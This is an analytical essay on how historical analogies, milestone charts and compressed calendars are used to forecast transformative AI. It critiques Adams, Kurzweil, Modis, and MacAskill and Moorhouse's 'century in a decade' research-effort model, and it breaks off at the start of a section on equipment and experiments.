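# How historical analogies and compressed timelines are used to forecast transformative AI

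## What is being forecast, and how an argument from history works

People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) have little direct evidence about systems that nobody has built yet, so many argue from the past. Some expect AI to be another Industrial Revolution, only faster. Others expect it to spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did, and still others expect it to produce a century of technological progress in ten years. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, complain that the usual comparisons, with the printing press, steam power and electricity, give a sense of scale without specifying which property of the old technology AI shares. Someone who calls AI a new printing press might be making any of three different forecasts: that it will circulate text more widely, that it will weaken established authorities, or that culture will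 change quickly.

### Transformative AI

Much of the debate concerns *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The agricultural revolution turned hunter-gatherers into settled farmers. The industrial revolution, in Britain from the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, brought factories and steam power and began the economic growth that has continued since.

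The definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The paper also gives a more detailed test, which an AI system can pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of this size. It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment worldwide in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of human workers. Or it could drive the transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons. A system might qualify while lacking many human abilities, so *transformative AI* is a broader term than *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

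Readers tend to underestimate how large a change this definition implies. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser found that most people misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually means something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than any that accompanied the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

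*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) separates three sizes of change that people call "transformative". Nuclear weapons permanently changed one domain, warfare. Electricity changed most of life, but on its own it did not alter long-run trends in human welfare as the Industrial Revolution did. The paper reserves its top level, "radically transformative", for the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and this level corresponds to Karnofsky's term "transformative AI". So a forecaster who compares AI with electricity and one who compares it with the Industrial Revolution may disagree about how large the change will be, even before they consider how fast it will come.

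Even at the top level, forecasters use different thresholds. Some look for a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay about planning around uncertain dates, uses a lower threshold, such as AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable. A world economy growing three times as fast as today's would probably meet Forethought's threshold but not the tenfold one.

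### Arrival, improvement and social change

"When will transformative AI happen?" can mean when AI with the necessary abilities will first exist, how fast those abilities will then improve, or how fast society will change as a result. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, trace much expert disagreement to separate disputes about capability, "takeoff" (the speed of improvement once AI is advanced) and *diffusion* (the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention). They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

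In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap may not reflect the time these researchers allow for diffusion, because Sarma and colleagues cite it as evidence that the wording of a question affects the answer. The estimates were also unstable. In a single year, the first had moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

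Even the word "arrival" is ambiguous. Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more, but Muehlhauser explains that the date may mark a point by which AI has made the upheaval more or less inevitable, rather than the upheaval itself. Historical comparisons make these questions even harder to keep apart. The history of electrification, for example, has some bearing on how long firms take to adopt an existing machine, but almost none on when a machine will be able to do original research.

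As of December 2026, AI has advanced furthest in capability. The strongest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In a 2025 poll cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by 2040; another quarter gave it 30 percent. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Progress in automating AI research is more uneven. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them, up from 23 percent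 in March. But when Epoch AI had two models try to invent a training method for *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the better one achieved only 15 percent of the gain from a recent human invention. AI does not yet do most of the world's paid work, and it has not caused anything like the change that followed the Industrial Revolution.

### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy runs from a *source case*, the known past case, to a *target case*, the unknown one:

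1. The source case has features A and B.
2. The target case has feature A.
3. So the target case probably has feature B.

The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, and how much support it gets depends on the link between A and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with swans and line segments. Having the same colour, among swans, follows the same logical rules as having the same length, among lines. In both cases, if the first matches the second and the second matches the third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to infer that lines of the same length do, because the shared logic has nothing to do with flocking. Adding more similarities of this kind does not strengthen the inference.

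The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal connection between A and B in the source case. That may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and suggested, without a causal account, that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted the fluid. But he then called for an experiment. Someone forecasting a one-time transformation of the world economy cannot run one first, so must rely much more on knowing the causes.

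Differences between the cases matter as much as similarities. Pietsch argues in *A causal approach to analogy* that a predictive analogy holds when the differences between source and target are causally irrelevant to the prediction.

Both checks apply to the familiar argument that AI will take decades to spread because steam power did. Here A is usefulness in many industries and B is slow spread. But usefulness in many industries does not slow adoption, and might well hasten it. The argument needs some other shared feature that caused the delay, and the forecast depends on which feature that was.

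If steam spread slowly because somebody had to build, haul and install every engine, the comparison fails for software, which cloud services deliver almost at once. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But if steam spread slowly because owners had to rearrange their workplaces and retrain their workers before an engine paid for itself, the same cause may well hold AI back too. The ChatGPT figure does not refute this, since a person can open an account without changing how a firm operates. Historians can help establish how much each cause mattered for steam, but finding out whether the same causes affect AI requires studying firms today. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment, a complication that did not arise with steam.

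Arguments for fast change have to pass the same test. One such argument is that machines took over much of the work of human muscle and lasting economic growth followed, so growth will jump again when AI takes over much of the work of human minds. This assumes that replacing muscle caused the growth. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that steam, or any other single technology, brought about the Industrial Revolution, and think a cluster of technologies interacting with social conditions is a more likely cause. They add that AI may itself be such a cluster, since one underlying method has produced language, vision and robotics systems. The comparison could therefore still hold, but this doesn't establish that replacing muscle caused the earlier growth.

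Qadri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of features that might carry over. Some consequences follow from how a technology works. The printing press, for example, by its nature produced thousands of identical copies. Others depend on circumstances. The press contributed to the break-up of the Catholic Church only because translators put texts into everyday languages and local princes gave political protection. Consequences of this second kind are a poor basis for prediction where similar circumstances are absent. Qadri and colleagues concede that the line between the two kinds is open to argument.

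There is no general rule for deciding which analogies are valid and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, not even a plausible candidate for one. Pietsch thinks this has made philosophers too pessimistic, because they don't distinguish analogies that merely suggest a theory from analogies that predict. Medical researchers rely on the predictive kind when they test a drug on mice to learn what it will do in people. This defence is reasonable, but it supports AI forecasting less than it supports medicine. Drug researchers can learn from many past trials when results in mice fail to carry over to people, whereas forecasters of transformative AI have two revolutions and a modest list of widely used technologies.

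### Three jobs for an analogy

An analogy can convey a magnitude, show that something is possible, or give a probability or a date.

Muehlhauser's charts show how large a change the word "transformative" refers to. They need no evidence about AI to do this, and they would do it equally well if transformative AI never arrived.

Showing that something is possible requires a real precedent and no known reason why the target case could not follow it. Karnofsky notes that two such transitions have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and concludes that it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. This kind of conclusion, which philosophers call "modal", is a reason to take the idea seriously but does not establish how probable it is.

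A probability or a date is much harder to justify, and Karnofsky's two transitions do little to settle either. Two events in 10,000 years is a rate of one every 5,000 years, or a 0.4 percent chance in any 20-year period. One event in 300 years gives about 7 percent. The estimate changes about seventeenfold depending on where the count starts, and neither calculation includes any information about AI. Karnofsky did give a probability of at least 10 percent within 20 years, but he based it mainly on detailed conversations with AI researchers about recent progress and the remaining technical obstacles, and did not derive it from the two transitions.

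A historical analogy that is good enough for one purpose can mislead when used for another. Sarma and colleagues consider historical analogies of limited value for forecasting AGI because nothing like it has happened before. They still cite the two to four decades between the first electrification of American factories and productivity gains across the sector, to show that a long gap between invention and effect can occur. But they warn against assuming that the gap for AI will be the same length.

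### Inside view, outside view and reference class

An *inside view* is a forecast based on the causes at work in the case at hand, such as the plan, the remaining steps and the known obstacles. Karnofsky used this approach in his conversations with researchers. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) warn that inside views tend to be overoptimistic because forecasters anchor on a scenario and leave out statistics on past cases.

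A forecaster taking an *outside view* sets those details aside and predicts from the record of similar cases. Someone who can do a fifth of a project each day will predict five days on the inside view. If all their earlier projects ended just before the deadline, and this one is due in 30 days, the outside-view forecast is about 30 days.

The *reference class* is the set of past cases that the forecaster counts as similar. In McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled asking a colleague on a textbook project how comparable teams had fared. The colleague estimated that 40 percent had failed and that the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish.

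Reference class forecasting suits fields with many comparable cases. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's advice that planners use it alongside traditional methods. According to the forum LessWrong, the meaning of "outside view" has since widened. "Steam took decades" might be called an outside view today, but its reference class has only one member, and forecasters disagree about which other cases belong in it.

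### Transformationalists and skeptics

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the people who argue about AI's future into *transformationalists*, who hold that continued development of AI will profoundly change society, and *skeptics*, who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has strong and weak members. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, regard the change as certain, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, regard it as likely. Strong skeptics think long-range predictions about technology are not worth making, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI to ten years for this reason. Weak skeptics do make long-range predictions, but with different models.

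Three questions divide the camps: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how anyone would recognise it, how long a stretch of history can support a prediction, and whether technological progress will accelerate, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini hold that no answer to these questions can be scientifically proven. They conclude that the dispute is better understood as a philosophical disagreement about the history and future of technological change than as one about AI technology itself.

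Their best evidence is a long-running dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the record, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens. Because the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, we can't tell from the past record alone which of them is right.

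Extrapolating from past growth has misled both forecasters who expected a plateau and those who expected acceleration. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and in 2005 expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 percent and still rising. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would be heading towards infinity by 2025.

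Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of argument on transformationalists, who must show that machine intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that exponential progress will continue. This is fair to Kurzweil, whose case rests on a law of history, but less fair to someone like Karnofsky, who claimed only a probability of 10 percent or more and needed no such law. Mathematicians can check a machine's proof without agreeing on what intelligence is, so the results of 2026 are evidence about what AI can do, however one reads the past. They are much weaker evidence about how fast the rest of the economy will change, and on that question both camps still rely heavily on history.

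## Compressed calendars and what they can show

Writers often use a *compressed calendar*, which squeezes a long period into a short, familiar one, to convey how recently the modern world appeared or how fast it may soon change. The astronomer Carl Sagan, for example, fitted the history of the universe into a single year, with the Big Bang on 1 January and the present at midnight on 31 December. This changes only the units in which we measure the past. A replay instead imagines that events happened faster, with a century's worth taking place within ten years, so that people would have had less time to respond to each one.

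### Human history as one year

If the roughly 300,000 years since *Homo sapiens* appeared are compressed into one year, a day stands for about 820 years, an hour for 34 years and a minute for 7 months. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so it occupies the last 4 percent of the year, or about 15 days. The table shows the same calculation for industry and for deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI and became prominent in 2012. The last column uses Sagan's scale, with the universe's age set at 13.8 billion years.

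| Event | Years before 2026 | Time before midnight, human history as a year | Time before midnight, universe as a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 1 year | 11 minutes |
| Farming | 12,000 | 15 days | 27 seconds |
| Industry | 250 | 7 hours | 0.6 seconds |
| Deep learning | 14 | 25 minutes | 0.03 seconds |

Rescaling history to a calendar year preserves the ratios between ages, so it adds no evidence beyond the dates themselves. Farming, for example, is 48 times as old as industry in actual years and on both calendars. How recent an event looks, however, depends heavily on where the calendar starts. Deep learning begins 25 minutes before midnight on one calendar and three hundredths of a second before midnight on the other. Even the start of human history is open to choice. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) dates *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago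 and "modern humans" to 106,000. Industry begins 4 hours before midnight if the year starts at the earlier date, and 21 hours before if it starts at the later one.

The impression of acceleration comes from the choice of entries. The table has nothing between January and mid-December, then three events close together. But Modis also lists the differentiation of human DNA types, the earliest burials and the first rock art, which would fall in early May, late August and mid-November. A calendar with those three entries and farming would give much less of this impression.

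Extending the pattern gives very different forecasts depending on which events are listed. The gap between the first humans and farming was 288,000 years, and the gap between farming and industry was 11,750 years, about one twenty-fifth as long. If the next gap shrinks by the same factor, it will last 480 years, which puts the next transformation around 2255. But if deep learning counts as an entry, the latest gap was only 236 years, and by the same factor the next transformation should have come around 2022, more than two centuries earlier. The debate over transformative AI is about whether deep learning belongs on the same list as farming and industry, so anyone who includes it has assumed the answer.

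History may still have accelerated. World population and output grew far faster after 1800 than before, and economists can measure this without choosing which events to include. These measurements are the evidence for acceleration, and a compressed calendar only helps people grasp how large the change was.

### Henry Adams and the law of acceleration

A milestone chart is a compressed calendar with a curve drawn through the events and often extended past the present. Henry Adams made an early version in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), which he opened by warning that "images are not arguments". He measured progress by the useful power the world got from coal, which had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because each ton yielded three or four times as much power by the end. As a test, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it seven times,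 once for each decade back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower. The arithmetic is right, but it tests very little because Adams cited no actual ship of 1835 for comparison.

Adams had no figures for the years before 1820. He wrote that power might have doubled every 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth century, but that the period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". To save trouble, he carried a uniform rate back to 1400, so more than four-fifths of the five-century series is assumption. Based on this series, he expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power, though he also allowed that progress might reach limits of growth, as a plant does.

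The forecast for 2025 that Fisher and Severini cite came from a 1909 essay by Adams, printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, rather than from coal. Adams divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years had led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The square root of 300 is about 17.5, so an electric phase would end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is about 4, so a final "ethereal" phase would bring human thought to its limit in 1921.

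Adams reached 2025 only by supposing that the mechanical phase might last another hundred years, until 2000. The next two phases would then last 20 years and about four and a half years.

A worse fault than the rule's first date is that it takes the square root of a length of time, so its results depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so a historian who counted in months would have given the electric phase five years and ended it in 1905. Counting in centuries would have ended it in 2073.

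### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological progress accelerates because people use the tools from each stage to build the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced transistors. Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years. At that pace, the twenty-first century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and the first 100 years' worth would take only 25 years.

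Both figures follow if each decade is counted at the rate of progress reached by its end. The ten decades then contribute 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years of progress, for a total of 20,460. The first 25 years contribute 20, 40 and half of 80, which is exactly 100. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the century yields about 14,800 years of progress, and the first 100 of those take 30 calendar years. The two calculations put the first full century of progress at 2026 and 2031 respectively. It is hard to see how anyone could check either date, because technological progress has no agreed unit.

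The law is less explosive than some critics have assumed. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the first 20 years' worth of progress at the initial rate takes 12.5 years, the second 6.6 and the third 4.5, but the total never becomes infinite. Kurzweil himself writes that growth rates stay finite, though extraordinarily large. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, instead takes him to expect one doubling in 14 years, another in 7 "and so on", and finds that this quickly becomes absurd. That pattern would be absurd, because if every period were half as long as the last, infinitely many of them would fit in before 2028.

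### Why a milestone chart always ends at the present

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart of major events in the evolution of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, from long gaps in the distant past to short gaps in recent times.

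Kevin Drum extended this line to the present in *the singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005). Kurzweil expected the singularity, a point at which technology changes too fast for unaided people to follow, to come about 40 years later. Drum objected that, by the extended line, it should already be "right on our doorstep". The writer Kevin Kelly went further in The Technium, an online book in progress, arguing that any such chart will show a singularity at the moment someone draws it.

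Kelly is right about the axis. On a logarithmic scale of "years ago", the distance from 1,000 years ago to 100 is the same as from 100 to 10 or from 10 to 1. The present is infinitely far along this scale, so the line can keep approaching it without ever reaching the future. If someone redraws the chart in 2050 with a new set of recent events, the line will lead to 2050.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a trend can be extended only if it is plotted on a linear time axis, and that even then the forecaster must show that the technologies behind it will not run out. He said the milestone chart was meant to show only that acceleration had happened. This defence is fair, but it means the chart can't be used to predict when anything will happen.

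### Who chooses the milestones

The chart may not even establish the acceleration. Modis compiled its data by merging 15 timelines into 28 milestones, and is frank about their quality. Only 12 of the timelines were independent. One consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another had no dates until Modis supplied them. Some entries came from an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class. Sagan's cosmic calendar was the only dated source that ran from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

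To turn the list into a curve, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and then assumed that all milestones were about equally important:

change = importance ÷ time until the next milestone

If importance is constant, a milestone followed by a 50-year gap must have introduced twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap. The curve of rising "change" therefore shows only the inverse of the gaps between milestones and includes no separate measurement of change.

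An exponential fitted to this curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they would arrive every six days, and less than a year later change would become infinite. That forecast has failed. Modis preferred an S-curve, which put the next milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146, and noted in its support that no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone had appeared by 2012. But the breakthrough of deep learning is now usually dated to 2012. If AI proves transformative, later compilers may well count that as a milestone, about two decades before the S-curve's first date and three years after the exponential's.

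Playing devil's advocate, Modis also raises a more general objection. People know more about recent events than about distant ones, and fewer events stand out the further back one looks. That alone could produce the crowding towards the present. For example, an acquaintance insisted that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. Modis asks whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will.

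A scholar in 1500 could have drawn a similar chart. From the invention of farming to 1500, Modis's list has gaps of about 8,200, 6,100, 2,500, 1,000 and 900 years. The scholar would surely have added recent events such as the printing press (about 1450) and Columbus's voyage (1492). These are only about 40 years apart, so the world might have seemed about to change every few years. The next milestone on Modis's list is the Industrial Revolution, dated to about 1777. The list combines the printing press, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method into a single milestone, but has three separate milestones between 1900 and 1995.

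Still, this objection works only against lists of events. It does not explain why a dollar buys far more computation than it used to, which is the kind of measure Kurzweil's 2012 reply to Modis relies on. Kurzweil writes that the law of accelerating returns concerns the capacity and price-performance of information technologies. He agrees with Modis that each method follows an S-curve, but argues that the overall trend continues from one method to the next. By his account, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys had grown exponentially for over a century without slowing. He argues that Modis's examples of growth that levelled off, such as population and deaths in car accidents, do not count against the law because they are not information technologies.

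The reply shows that Kurzweil doesn't think every exponential lasts for ever. But it also makes the law narrower than it was in 2001, when the 20,000 years referred to technological progress in general. Cheaper computation might speed up progress in medicine or energy, but showing that it will requires a further argument about what computers can do. In another reply to Modis, Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of the singularity, asked how much computation and software superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress will reach that level. Milestones from the history of the universe have little bearing on either question.

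### The last century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI is likely to produce a *century in a decade*, meaning a hundred years' worth of technological progress in ten. They use a compressed calendar to convey what this would be like, imagining that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925.

MacAskill and Moorhouse view the past differently from Kurzweil. Their unit is a century of progress at roughly the rate of the last one, so a tenfold speed-up would be a break from the trend, caused by AI. In Kurzweil's account, progress was already about a thousand times faster in 2000 than in 1900, and the trend itself produces a tenfold rise about every 33 years. Both accounts predict very fast change, but anyone who cites them together to support that prediction is relying on incompatible histories.

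An event that happened *y* years after the start of 1925 moves to *y*/10 years after it. The moon landing, 44.5 years in, would move to about 4.5 years in, the middle of 1929. Intervals also shrink to a tenth. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 20 times in 40 years, which is an increase of about a millionfold. In the replay, this increase takes four years.

| Interval | Actual length | One tenth | Figure in MacAskill and Moorhouse |
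|---|---|---|---|
| First nonstop Pacific flight to moon landing, 1931–1969 | 37.8 years | 3.8 years | less than 4 years |
| Discovery of fission to first bomb test, 1938–1945 | 2,403 days | 240 days | around 200 days |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 2,193 days | 219 days | about 7 months |
| Start of Manhattan Project to Hiroshima, 1942–1945 | 1,089 days | 109 days | three months |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | 13 days | 31 hours | 31 hours |

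The interval from fission to the bomb should be 240 days, and the interval from the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima is closer to three and a half months than to three. Neither correction affects the argument. The paper's other figures for the missile crisis are harder to check. The paper gives President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader Khrushchev's ultimatum, which implies that he actually deliberated for 3 hours and 20 minutes. Whether he did depends on which messages and meetings one counts.

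### Faster technology and people at the old speed

If every process sped up equally, including human thought, history would follow the same course and nobody in it would feel rushed. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill calls it a philosophical question whether such a change would even be possible or meaningful. The replay matters only because some things would not speed up. People would still need as long as ever to think, talk and learn, and many institutions have fixed timetables, so speeding up technology alone would have the same effect as slowing down everyone who has to deal with it.

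MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also imagine a century that keeps its full length and all its technology, but in which people are awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. That is a tenth of a waking day of 16 hours and 40 minutes, so people have as much waking time for each new technology as in the ten-year replay. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a century in a decade may be an understatement. In the interview, MacAskill imagines a thousand years in a decade, with a medieval king who must replace bows and arrows with atomic weapons while learning that he is descended from monkeys. At that speed, the equivalent waking day would be 10 minutes long.

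The drowsy century understates the difficulty in one respect. It still contains 25 American presidential elections and several generations of schoolchildren, whereas the ten years after 1925 included only two elections and were shorter than one childhood. Institutions learn partly by trial and error over human lifetimes, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to be too slow if a century's progress happens in a decade.

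The ten-year replay, however, exaggerates some of the pressure, because it shortens things that faster technology would not. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days partly because people needed days to argue, draft letters and wait for replies. Most of that would take just as long if people still worked at the same speed. Faster engineering could still shorten a crisis by bringing forward an outside deadline, such as the day enemy missiles become ready to fire. The replay is more convincing about how often crises would come. It averages more than one nuclear close call a year, and officials would have to handle each before they had learned much from the last.

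The best evidence that haste would matter comes from Robert F. Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote his belief that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's opinion of one crisis, but he knew what the alternatives had been, and 24 hours is close to the replay's 31 hours.

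A more serious difficulty is that slow institutions may hold technology back instead of being overwhelmed by it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US Food and Drug Administration as an example of rigid scheduling, because it has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. This may be part of the reason a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology moved ten times as fast, a month's wait would cover as much progress as ten months do now. But in this example the agency delayed the vaccine without being dangerously strained by it. Nuclear power may be a similar case. It spread unusually fast in the 1970s until, by Modis's account, opposition from environmentalists slowed it down.

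If regulators and public opposition can restrain most new technologies, the technology people actually use will advance at well under ten times the old rate, and the strain will be correspondingly smaller. The greatest danger would come from technologies that can spread without permission, such as software, and from weapons that governments rush to build because they fear their rivals. Several of the replay's most alarming examples are weapons of this kind.

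AI could also make up for some of the lost time by advising decision-makers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this might help significantly, though the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would still limit good decisions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill said he expected companies to hand over decisions to AI quite quickly and governments to be much slower, because of rules on data privacy and procurement. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Congress could sit 24 hours a day, with members taking turns. MacAskill found the idea interesting but doubted it would provide nearly enough time.

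The replay gives good reason to think that if technology moved ten times as fast and people and institutions did not, those in charge would have far less time to think about each development and would probably make worse decisions about some of them. This is a reason to prepare, even for someone who thinks a century of progress in a decade has only a modest chance of happening. The replay is not evidence that the speed-up will happen, because it assumes the speed-up from the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for the speed-up separately, based on how quickly AI could add to the world's research effort.

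## Deriving a century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse derive the speed-up from the growth of *research effort*, the total work that people and machines put into finding new ideas, measured in equivalent human researchers. Their argument has five premises:

1. Technology advances faster when more research effort goes into it.
2. The research effort of AI systems is growing at least 25-fold a year, while that of human researchers grows about 4 percent a year.
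3. AI research effort will reach parity with human research effort.
4. It will keep growing fast for at least a decade after that.
5. AI can substitute for human researchers, and experiments, equipment and delays will not hold it back too much.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" concludes that the ten years after AI research effort reaches parity with human research effort will more likely than not bring at least a century of technological progress. It predicts parity within two decades, and says this could well happen much sooner. The forecast allows for a lag of a few years before the extra research turns into technology.

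### Counting AI researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse get the 25-fold figure by supposing that AI companies use all their progress to run more copies of a model of fixed ability. The cost of running such a model has been falling about tenfold a year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) from GPT-3.5, and less than three years later a somewhat better model cost about 4 cents for the same amount. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of copies would grow about 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5).

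The true figure could be higher, because companies can make models smarter as well as more numerous, and in some fields one exceptional researcher is worth hundreds of others. But a footnote in the same paper suggests a lower one. A model half the size costs half as much to run and needs half as much training data, so training it takes a quarter of the computation. By this reasoning, the yearly tenfold gain in effective training computation cuts running costs only 3.2-fold, and AI research effort grows 8-fold a year. The fall in actual prices fits the higher figure better, though cheaper chips account for part of it.

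MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, which is the ratio of 2,400 percent annual growth to 4 percent. This ratio overstates the gap for their purposes, because their model depends on how often effort doubles. AI effort grows 25-fold each year, so it doubles about 4.6 times a year. Human research effort doubles about every 18 years, so AI effort doubles roughly 80 times as often.

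### The idea production function

An *idea production function* is a formula that links research effort and the existing level of technology to the rate of technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse take theirs from a standard family of economic growth models:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- **A** is the level of technology, measured by productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.
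- **S** is research effort.
- **α** is a constant that sets the scale.
- **λ**, set at 0.75, reflects how much effort goes to waste when many researchers work at once, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. A hundred times as much effort speeds up progress only about 32-fold (100^0.75).
- **β**, set at 2.4, reflects how much harder progress gets as technology advances. Once A has doubled, the same research effort produces less than a fifth of the growth rate it did before.

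Both values come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* found diminishing returns in every area it examined. For example, doubling the density of computer chips on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The value of λ is partly an assumption, because economists find it hard to distinguish the waste caused by crowding from the growing difficulty of the problems. It may also be too low for AI. Ekerdt and Wu, cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, attribute about half of the apparent crowding effect to less able people entering research as the field expands, a problem that extra copies of an AI model would not have.

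In this formula, more research effort speeds up growth and a higher level of technology slows it down. The two effects balance when productivity grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If research effort grows 4 percent a year, productivity grows 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year. A century at that rate multiplies productivity by about 3.5, which is what "a century of progress" means in the model.

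### How much research effort a century needs

To fit a century of progress into a decade, productivity has to grow 12.5 percent a year. Research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to make progress ten times as fast. It must then grow 40 percent a year, ten times the usual rate, because the remaining problems get harder ten times as quickly. Ten years of 40 percent growth is a 29-fold increase, so research effort must rise by a factor of about 620 (21.5 × 29) in total.

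This is something of an underestimate because it compounds the 40 percent once a year. The formula assumes continuous growth, which raises the total above 1,000. Research effort is also unlikely to jump 21-fold all at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it would be enough for effort to grow steadily, doubling about once a year, but solving the equation exactly gives only 81 years of progress at that pace. For a full century of progress, effort must grow 2.2-fold a year, or about 2,700-fold over the decade.

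These corrections matter little if AI research effort grows as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. In their conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing by the time AI reaches parity. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running models doubles, so research effort grows 5-fold, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would raise productivity about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. The exact solution is a 33-fold increase, or about 280 years.

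By definition, AI reaches parity when it adds as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. Doubling research effort makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, so nearly all of the century of progress comes from growth after parity.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write in their summary of the paper that current trends would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. That may be right, but progress could fall well short of a century's worth without such a halt. They point out that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, research effort would still grow far faster than it does now. But it would grow about 24 percent a year, which gives only about 19 years of progress in the decade.

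### Equipment, experiments and waiting

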